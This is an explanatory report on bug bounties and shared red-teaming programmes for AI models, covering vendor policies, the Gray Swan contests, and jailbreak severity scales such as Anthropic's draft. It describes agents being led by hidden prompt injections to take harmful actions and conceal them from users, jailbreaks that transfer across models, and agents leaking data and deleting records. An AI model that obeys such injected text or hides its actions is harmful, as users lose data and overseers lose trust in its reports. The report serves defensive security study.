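Since the study's data ended, developers have clarified their rules more than they have widened them. Google's new programme is the clearest example. It excludes prompt injection by name but pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, both of which prompt injections can do. Google also paid Guan for a prompt injection, though The Next Web doesn't give the amount. In effect, Google excludes only prompt injections that harm nobody else. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* adds that the separate bounty for its Chrome browser now pays for problems in AI features.

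OpenAI has moved further, and since its safety bounty opened in March 2026, it no longer fits the study's description of a vendor that sends AI issues to an unpaid channel. The bounty still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if the researcher can point to a specific fix. That condition reflects its earlier objection about unfixable flaws, but some reports can meet it.

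Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and harmful content from its public bounty in May 2026 and gave an email address for reporting them instead. It also has programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found in August 2026 that Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

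All five companies accept reports of at least some ordinary software vulnerabilities. They differ more on flaws that involve the model:

| Developer | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded by name, but some of its consequences qualify | Excluded; users can send feedback inside the product |
| OpenAI | Accepted if it harms a victim and works at least half the time | Universal jailbreaks in biology, by application |
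| Anthropic | Not named in the public policy, but Anthropic has paid for at least one | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, by application; cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, unpaid |
| Meta | – | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | – | Excluded; the company gives an email address |

A dash means that Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss prompt injection at that company.

### Agreeing on a common scope

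Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company. Someone reporting a universal jailbreak on biological threats this way could apply to bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI, but would have to use a feedback button at Google and an email address at SpaceXAI. A shared programme could replace these separate processes with one set of rules, but its members would first have to agree on them.

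Requiring every member to agree would quickly narrow a shared programme's scope. Suppose a programme recruits four vendors at random from those in the study that took a position on a flaw, and covers the flaw only if all four already accept it. The chance of coverage is 100% for unauthorised access to data, 60% for model extraction, 21% for prompt injection and 3% for harmful output. For jailbreaks it is zero, because only three vendors accepted them. Real members wouldn't be a random sample, and some might change their rules to join, but the easiest flaws to agree on would be those that ordinary software bounties already accept.

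Sharing a bounty programme usually helps least with those software flaws. The missing permission check that exposed Meta AI users' prompts affected only Meta, which handled it through its own bounty. A transferable jailbreak affects several companies at once, but companies agree least about whether to accept that kind of flaw. A shared programme limited to software could still be useful for components that many developers use, such as SGLang, the open-source program for running models. Four policies in the study accepted supply-chain flaws and one excluded them.

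A narrow scope can still attract many reports. Google excludes jailbreaks, but its invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Developers' rules for software flaws also differ in detail. Google's AI programme, for example, accepts attacks that persistently put a service out of action, while Anthropic's bounty excludes denial of service.

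Careful wording could help companies agree on more flaws. Companies that disagree about "prompt injection" might all accept a report that an outsider can make an AI agent hand over a customer's files. Google already defines its scope in roughly this way, and the study found that vendors more readily accept flaws described by the security goal they violate. A shared programme could therefore list the harms it covers instead of naming techniques.

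This approach helps less with jailbreaks, because an answer that counts as a jailbreak at a strict company may be allowed at another. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so in a shared programme Anthropic might have considered Amazon's report valid while other members saw nothing to fix.

Members could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a short list of tasks that all their models should refuse. Biological weapons are the obvious first choice, since Anthropic and OpenAI already pay for universal jailbreaks in that area. Cyberattacks may come next. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are working with Anthropic on a common way to grade cyber jailbreaks, even though Google's bounty doesn't accept such jailbreaks.

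Members also don't all need to accept the same kinds of flaws. The programme could require all of them to take reports about software and customer data, and let each choose the subjects on which it takes jailbreak reports. Willing companies could then start without waiting for the most reluctant one. But a company that didn't opt in to a subject would still have the flaw, so the programme would have to decide whether to warn it anyway.

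## Programmes that test several developers' systems at once

Several shared programmes already exist. In most of them, an organiser writes the rules and developers only decide whether to contribute, so the developers do not have to agree on a scope.

| Programme | Who pays | What it covers | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON contest, 2024 | The organisers | One open model and its safety filter | The model's developer |
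| Gray Swan's Arena | AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute | Models from many developers | Developers, mainly for their own models, and government institutes |
| huntr and 0DIN | The marketplace | Open-source machine-learning software (huntr) and generative AI (0DIN) | The marketplace first |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Companies that use open-source software | Open-source projects that opt in | The project first, and everyone else once it publishes an advisory |

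### The DEF CON contests

In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack AI systems on purpose to find their weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls it the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that point. The paper warns that such exercises become "merely performative" unless someone tracks the problems found, fixes them and checks the fixes.

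At the next year's contest, Generative Red Team 2, people responsible for the model were in the room with the hackers. The hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. The contest therefore covered only one developer's system, though several organisations ran it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports.

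To win a reward, participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its documentation. The organisers had deliberately made the documentation ambitious, claiming, for example, that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not make a rare failure look systematic by submitting only the attempts that produced it.

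Most disputes were over what counted as a flaw. Many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel replied that any probabilistic model will sometimes fail, and that it wanted evidence of a systematic problem. It sent most reports back at the first stage of review. This frustrated one participant, a security engineer, and during the first day the panel added $50 rewards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic failures. But jailbreaks were easy to mass-produce, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single examples, which frustrated the engineer again. The engineer then produced more systematic evidence, won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus, and finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

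The panel also struggled to decide which answers were harmful. Some were harmless or dangerous depending on why the user had asked, and some broke a law or taboo in one country but not in another.

This account mostly reflects the judges' view, since many of the paper's co-authors worked for the two organisations on the panel. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports won a reward, but a rough range can be worked out from the prize money. The engineer's remaining $350 was presumably seven $50 rewards. If everyone else's rewards were also either $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 reports.

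Some changes followed immediately. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation could be read as endorsing OLMo for legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. Ai2 changed the documentation to rule out that use, an easy fix that protects only people who read the documentation. While processing reports, the panel also found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, so they could report only its effects. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of both models to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but they wrote two months after the contest, too early to know whether this would happen.

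### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells software to protect them, runs an online contest platform called the Arena. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests since September 2024, covering 147 models, with more than $1 million paid in prizes. Four of the contests show how much they have grown:

| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
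|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | At most 10,000 | $40,000 |
| March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | – |

The dash means the tracker lists no prize total. Success rates aren't comparable between rows because the tasks differed, as did what counted as an attempt, which was a whole conversation in late 2025 but a single message in November 2026.

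According to Gray Swan, participants in the first contest tried to make models produce harmful output. Later contests targeted agents, which are models that can act using software tools. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the spring 2025 contest. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents in 44 simulated jobs, trying to make them leak private data, take forbidden actions or break other rules. Software judged the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals. Participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. Prompt injections hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly to the agent.

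The contest in late 2025 focused on these hidden prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios that Gray Swan designed with the UK institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

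A developer's own bounty can't produce a ranking like this. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, except that three models skipped some because they couldn't process images. It hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out a company, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The comparison is still imperfect because participants chose how to divide their time, and most models ran with their reasoning mode off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on. The difference in reasoning mode probably doesn't explain Gemini's last place, since in a later test reasoning made another model, Kimi K2, slightly harder to attack.

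The percentages are more reliable for ranking the models than for estimating real-world risk. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas real attackers would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit, but only for attacks that must succeed within one turn of a conversation.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, without the decline that software bounties see after their first weeks. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with a few words changed counted as a new success, and the steady rise doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of different flaws. Counting near-duplicates also lowers the price per success. The contests paid less than $3 per success in spring 2025 and less than $5 late that year, compared with roughly $1,160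 per reward in Chrome's bounty, but thousands of the Arena's successes may exploit the same few underlying weaknesses. These figures also exclude the cost of running the models, building the scenarios and judging the results.

The contests have become a regular part of model testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of the prompt injection contest between January and August 2026. In the November 2026 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and only 26% of participants broke any model.

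Reflection and other developers are also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for prompt injections against the versions of agents that customers use. This should reveal more about real risk than the simulated jobs do, because a finished product may have filters and permission checks that a simulation lacks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with AI developers in October 2026, its largest prize pool so far.

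### How far attacks carried over

The Arena has produced some of the most direct evidence that one flaw can affect several developers' models. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks in the spring 2025 contest carried over from one model to another. Zou works with Gray Swan, which gains business when companies worry about such attacks, but the later contest's more detailed results support the general finding.

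Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models, plus two that had not been in the contest. The results were lopsided:

- The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.
- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but worked 25–64% of the time on other weak models.
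- Across the whole set, 2.5% of attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL.

A rate of 44–81% is high, given that an attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model. When the team repeated attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, the success rate was 50% or more. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack strong enough to get past good safety training exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions, which the weaker models share.

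The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks, some of which may be variants of one another. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the collection probably contains more transferable attacks than a set of independent discoveries would.

The most widely successful template appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person. The attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. With separate bounties, that person would have had to report the same weakness to each company.

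### Who sees the results

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on models with downloadable weights. Besides Gray Swan, only the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the results can also improve future security evaluations.

This arrangement keeps each company's failures from its competitors, but it can also withhold attacks that would work on those competitors' models. Anthropic receives the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5. The results on transfer suggest that these attacks would often work on OpenAI's and Google's models too, but neither company gets them unless a participant also used them successfully on that company's model or on an open one. So the most transferable attacks go to the developer whose model was the hardest to break, and may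 not reach the developers with more to fix. The two institutes hold the full data, so they could warn the other developers.

Gray Swan also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models it tested. Researchers can study these real examples with little risk to the closed models, but people who run downloaded copies of Qwen are less protected.

### Marketplaces for flaws

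Contests last a few weeks and cover models chosen in advance, while a marketplace can buy reports about many companies' products year-round. huntr pays for vulnerabilities in open-source machine-learning software, the same kind of software as SGLang. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in generative AI. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a company's model may therefore be able to sell it even if the company's own bounty excludes jailbreaks.

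A marketplace can't fix the flaws it buys, so its value to users depends on how it passes reports on. Longpre and colleagues list 0DIN among the reporting systems that share reports with other organisations and provide for public disclosure, though it doesn't let people report anonymously. Its reporting form has nine required fields, compared with 13 at CERT/CC. The sharing policy is encouraging, but it doesn't show how quickly a vendor hears about a flaw or whether the vendor acts on it.

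Results are also hard for outsiders to judge, as with 0DIN's own count of its jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. A more useful figure for both huntr and 0DIN would be the number of purchased reports that a vendor independently confirmed and fixed.

### The Internet Bug Bounty

Companies have been paying into common bounty funds for longer in ordinary software than in AI. Facebook, Microsoft and HackerOne launched the Internet Bug Bounty in November 2013 to reward people who find vulnerabilities in open-source software, which many companies use and no single company is responsible for. At first, a few organisations each committed $100,000 a year and volunteers ran the programme. The Internet Bug Bounty's *Pool our resources to strengthen key software dependencies*, a presentation for potential sponsors, called this arrangement neither sustainable nor fair.

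The presentation also described an incentive to delay telling a popular open-source project about a vulnerability, because the finder could earn more by approaching the companies that used the project one at a time. In several cases, someone at one of those companies took the finding and claimed bounties for it elsewhere. A single payment from a common fund would remove the need to go from company to company.

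HackerOne (2021) relaunched the programme in September 2021 with Elastic, Facebook, Figma, GitHub, Shopify and TikTok as partners. Each partner would contribute 1% to 10% of its existing bounty spending. The finder received 80% of each reward, and the project that fixed the vulnerability received 20%.

In the presentation's examples, a partner that normally pays $5,000 for a critical vulnerability contributes 10% of that, or $500. If 50 partners each contribute $500 for a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the total is $25,000, of which the finder gets $20,000 and the OpenSSL project gets $5,000. With ten partners, the total is $5,000.

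Under this formula, free-riding shrinks the reward, whereas in the earlier example of four developers it raised the bill for those that stayed. If 40 of the 50 partners left, the other ten would still pay $500 each. But if too many companies hold back, the reward may become too small to attract anyone.

By its relaunch, the programme had paid $900,000 to nearly 300 people for more than 1,000 flaws, or roughly $900 per flaw. That is somewhat less than Chrome's bounty paid per reward, although the two programmes' bugs may have differed in severity. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, citing InfoWorld, puts the total by spring 2026 at more than $1.5 million.

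Finders had to report a vulnerability to the project first. Under the Internet Bug Bounty's policy, they could claim a reward only after the project had fixed the vulnerability and published an advisory. Every reward under these rules therefore corresponds to a published fix, which few bounties for AI models can match. But finders had to wait for overworked volunteers, and earned nothing if the volunteers never fixed the vulnerability.

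HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the programme on 27 March 2026 because, it said, AI-assisted research was finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. The programme was still paused in June. The 20% share was never likely to pay for much repair work. In one of the presentation's examples, a project with five sponsors gets $150 for fixing a high-severity vulnerability.

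The pause immediately affected projects that relied on the fund. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, had been part of the programme since 2016. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project has no budget of its own for rewards. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

HackerOne's commercial business was growing at the same time. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, so demand for bug reports hadn't collapsed. The commercial programmes probably fared better because a company with a commercial bounty can also pay staff to fix its own product, whereas the Internet Bug Bounty sent reports to volunteers. A shared fund for flaws in AI models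 would be better placed than the Internet Bug Bounty, because large developers employ people who can act on what it finds.

### Compared with inside teams and single-developer bounties

Shared programmes can bring in a wide range of people, but letting anyone join doesn't guarantee it. At DEF CON, most participants tried to get past OLMo's content filter, because hackers like that kind of challenge. A policy researcher was the one who noticed the problem with legal advice. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel could judge all the reports partly because the hackers had such similar experience.

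Participants also differ enormously in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of people had a disproportionate influence on the late 2025 results. Of the five attack templates that worked most widely, four came from one person each. The earlier probability example treated all outsiders as equally able, but much of the value of a large crowd in these contests seems to have come from a few exceptional people whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Sprague similarly argues that running more AI models adds little variety if they learned from similar data and examine the same targets. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to human researchers, but the duplicate reports in the Linux kernel support it.

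The Arena's clearest advantage is that it allows comparison between developers' models. Anthropic's bounty can show that nobody found a universal jailbreak of its own model in 1,000 hours, but not whether the same people would have broken a competitor's model in ten hours. A developer's staff can test competitors' models too, but readers have good reason to distrust a company's published ranking of itself and its rivals. FAR.AI's leaderboard also compares developers, but it uses attacks assembled in advance, while the Arena uses people who change their approach as they go.

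Contests usually give less access than internal work, though more than an ordinary user has. Arena participants knew their targets and got quick feedback, but they couldn't see inside the models. Publishing more about a model doesn't fully solve this. Ai2 publishes far more than most developers do, but participants at DEF CON still couldn't see how the organisers had connected the filter. Like internal work, contests can test models early enough to fix problems before customers are exposed. The spring 2025 contest included several unreleased models.

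It is harder to establish whether developers used that time well. In the transfer tests, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement could have come from the contest data, Google's own security work or better general training. Only a developer can say which attacks it trained against and whether a fix also stopped new variants. Bounties run by one company have the same problem unless the company publishes how many reports led to changes, as Google did.

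None of this measures whether a shared crowd finds more flaws than a developer's own staff. The Arena's contests compare models under attack by much the same crowd. A direct test would give staff and outsiders the same unreleased model, the same number of hours and the same definition of success. Anthropic's open contest in February 2025 came fairly close, but it allowed outsiders to be compared only with automated tests, not with Anthropic's own experts. The most useful result of a direct test would be the number of flaws that only one group found. If outsiders mostly repeated what the staff already knew, the developer would do better to hire more staff, even if the outsiders found more flaws in total.

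## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A shared programme that accepts jailbreaks has to decide how much to pay for each one, how quickly developers must respond and whom to tell before the public, all of which depend on how serious the jailbreak is. A company that runs its own bounty can judge seriousness privately. But when several companies pay into one fund, a member that considers a jailbreak trivial will object to paying $50,000 for it, and a finder who considers it critical will object to a long embargo.

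Each developer now judges for itself how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the problems are and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. Anthropic agrees that there is no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks are most urgent for developers or when governments should act. It wrote this after a jailbreak led to its newest models being taken off the market.

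### Why the software scale doesn't fit

The usual scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams. Version 4.0 is the latest, but *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used version 3.1 because researchers and vulnerability databases had not fully adopted 4.0.

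In version 3.1, a grader answers eight questions about a vulnerability. Four are about how hard it is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. One asks whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three ask whether the effect on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) is none, low or high. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Its core is the same kind of expression as the chance that somebody finds a flaw:

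1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Here "high" counts as 0.56, "low" as 0.22 and "none" as 0. The Meta AI bug that exposed other users' prompts would score about 6.5, or medium, if an attacker needed only an ordinary account. But a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon exposes nobody's data, alters no records and leaves the service running, so C, I and A are all zero. CVSS therefore scores it zero, regardless of how easy the jailbreak is or how dangerous the answer is.

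A grader can avoid the zero by interpreting "integrity" loosely, but then the scale hardly distinguishes one jailbreak from another. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated several kinds of jailbreak and found that most had the same impact and were about equally easy to exploit. It also rated threats with a method that factors in attackers' motives, from the security organisation OWASP. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating, and it rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none that high. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, still considers CVSS the right tool for many security flaws in AI systems, though not for safety flaws. That seems right, since CVSS can rate a data leak the same way whether or not a language model caused it.

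### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the findings first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

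On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter invoking national security powers. The order required Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

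Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic told officials that it was fairly simple, other models could achieve the same result, and it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Trump adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited by Qiaeru (2026).

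Severity may not have been the only consideration behind the order. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced it.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration attack. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself offers them little, because it might have produced more on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but its published comparison covers only what Amazon found.

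The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had reviewed the safeguards first. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the classifier that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier now blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers, and if Anthropic's tests were right, it can't have reduced attackers' options much.

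### Anthropic's draft, step by step

After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
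| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

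The grader first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated "Informational", or CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the useful answers hasn't gained much.

If capability gain is above zero, the grader scores the other three axes. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, while capability gain is about skill at hacking, so a jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers and still be hard for them to use.

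The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, where 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a low one. A fund that paid $1,000 for a low one would then have to pay $64,000 for a critical one to keep its rewards proportional to seriousness.

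This also helps explain the rule about zero. When each step on a scale multiplies the seriousness, adding scores works like multiplying the underlying quantities. Multiplying the quantities directly would give zero for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing, whatever the other factors were. But a zero score doesn't make a sum zero, so without a special rule a useless jailbreak could still get a high rating for being broad, easy and public.

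Finally, the grader may raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The model produced something serious enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- No repair is likely soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

The draft does not spell out whether a grader could use this discretion to rescue a jailbreak that stopped at zero.

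Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It announced no deadlines for lower severity levels, so a shared programme would have to set its own.

Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak gave almost no capability gain and would probably rate CJS-0. A sceptic could object that the company designed a scale that vindicates it, since the first axis measures what it had just argued over with the government. Capability gain is still the right thing to assess first, because withdrawing one model protects almost nobody if every competing model gives the same help.

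### One vulnerability at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a very widely used logging component. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very high. Even if the jailbreak worked on nothing else and scored zero for breadth, the grader could have raised the result to critical because the model had found a new and serious vulnerability in widely used software.

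Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects this vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. The model does the same thing as in the first case, but attackers now have better tools. SecurityBrief UK describes the principle as a test of whether a jailbreak creates new risk.

A bounty that grades a jailbreak against what other tools can already do would need to set a date for that comparison. Suppose a hunter reports a jailbreak in March and the developer grades it in June, after a competitor has released a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak. Comparing the jailbreak with the tools available in June would penalise the hunter for the developer's delay. It would be fairer to base the reward on the tools available when the report arrived, while the urgency of the repair should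 depend on the tools currently available.

### The industry body's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

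That list omits discoverability, though it comes from a headline and may be incomplete. The omission could be justified, because a jailbreak's discoverability can go from zero to the maximum as soon as somebody posts it online, and a rating that changes overnight is an awkward basis for a reward. But an embargo depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find the technique themselves, so a programme that dropped this axis would have to assess that likelihood separately.

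The clearest change is that the idea now has wider backing. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in its draft, and the Forum also represents OpenAI and Meta. However, the Forum's members don't have to use its proposal, and the Forum is still a group of developers.

### When the baseline moves

Measuring jailbreaks against current tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new generation of models lets attackers do 10% more than the last, no single step looks serious, yet after ten generations attackers can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". It compares a moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the tools available in a particular year, and treats the choice as an open question.

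A programme could use both baselines. It could use the moving baseline for rewards and repairs, and publish a second score against a fixed baseline so that governments can see the total change. The second score would take little extra work, though graders would need to keep a record of what the old tools could do.

Transferable jailbreaks cause a more immediate problem. If one technique works on five companies' models, each company could argue that the capability gain is zero because attackers can get the same help from the other four. All five would then rate a serious jailbreak "Informational". Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models as existing tools but doesn't specify whether a competitor's model counts if it must also be jailbroken.

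If jailbroken competitors count as existing tools, one badly protected model lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in all the others. The gap that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 shows why this matters. Graders would avoid the problem if they rated a transferable jailbreak once for all affected models and compared it with what people can get while every model's safeguards are working.

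The CJS scale also doesn't give a technique a higher score for working on several developers' models, because it measures breadth by tasks and targets. By contrast, the marketplace 0DIN triages its bounty reports with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which ranks techniques by how well they work across models, topics and scenarios. A shared programme exists largely to deal with flaws that affect several members, so it needs some measure of how well a technique works across models, at least for deciding whom to warn.

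### Would two graders agree?

A scale meant to settle disputes has to give similar results whoever uses it. Graders are most likely to disagree about capability gain, and errors there matter most. Suppose two graders agree that a jailbreak is broad, easy to use and public, but one gives it 1 for capability gain and the other gives it 0. The first adds the remaining scores and may reach a high level, while the second stops at CJS-0. A one-point difference on any other axis would change the sum by only one.

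This axis is also the hardest to measure, and FAR.AI's tests did not measure it directly. Earlier research found that jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. But Timm and colleagues cite newer work indicating that the effect disappears as models become more capable, so graders can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor advice.

Software can grade more consistently than people, but it also makes mistakes. In 2025 the automatic grader for version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests, had a false-safe rate of 17.1% (harmful answers it passed) and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% (harmless answers it flagged). MLCommons has since released version 1.0, so these rates are out of date. Even so, that grader had an easier job than a CJS grader would, because it only had to decide whether an answer was harmful,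 while a CJS grader would have to judge how much an answer adds to existing tools.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a finer scale for AI agents, which rates the worst action an agent actually took from 0 to 6. At level 0 the agent does only what its user asked, and at level 6 it takes a series of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record. A panel of AI judges agreed closely with a rule-based program that read the agents' logs. But the judges all tended to miss these escalating sequences, the most serious cases on the scale, so agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that a rating is correct.

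Grading actions is easier than grading advice because graders can check the log to see what the agent did. It also reveals problems that a count of successful attacks misses. In the same tests, one defence had no successful attacks by that count, but the agent still leaked information beyond its permitted scope.

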